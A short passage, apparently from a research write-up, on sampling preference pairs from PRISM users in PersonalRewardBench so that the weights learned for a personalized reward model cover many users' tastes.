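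In PersonalRewardBench, the 345 PRISM users outside the test group have about 8,000 pairs, slightly more than the STEM target set. If a developer learned weights from 250 of these pairs and took every pair from each person selected, the pairs would come from only about 11 people. Taking two pairs from each of 125 people would represent many more tastes, and those people's other pairs could serve as the earlier choices that a user-conditioned model needs.
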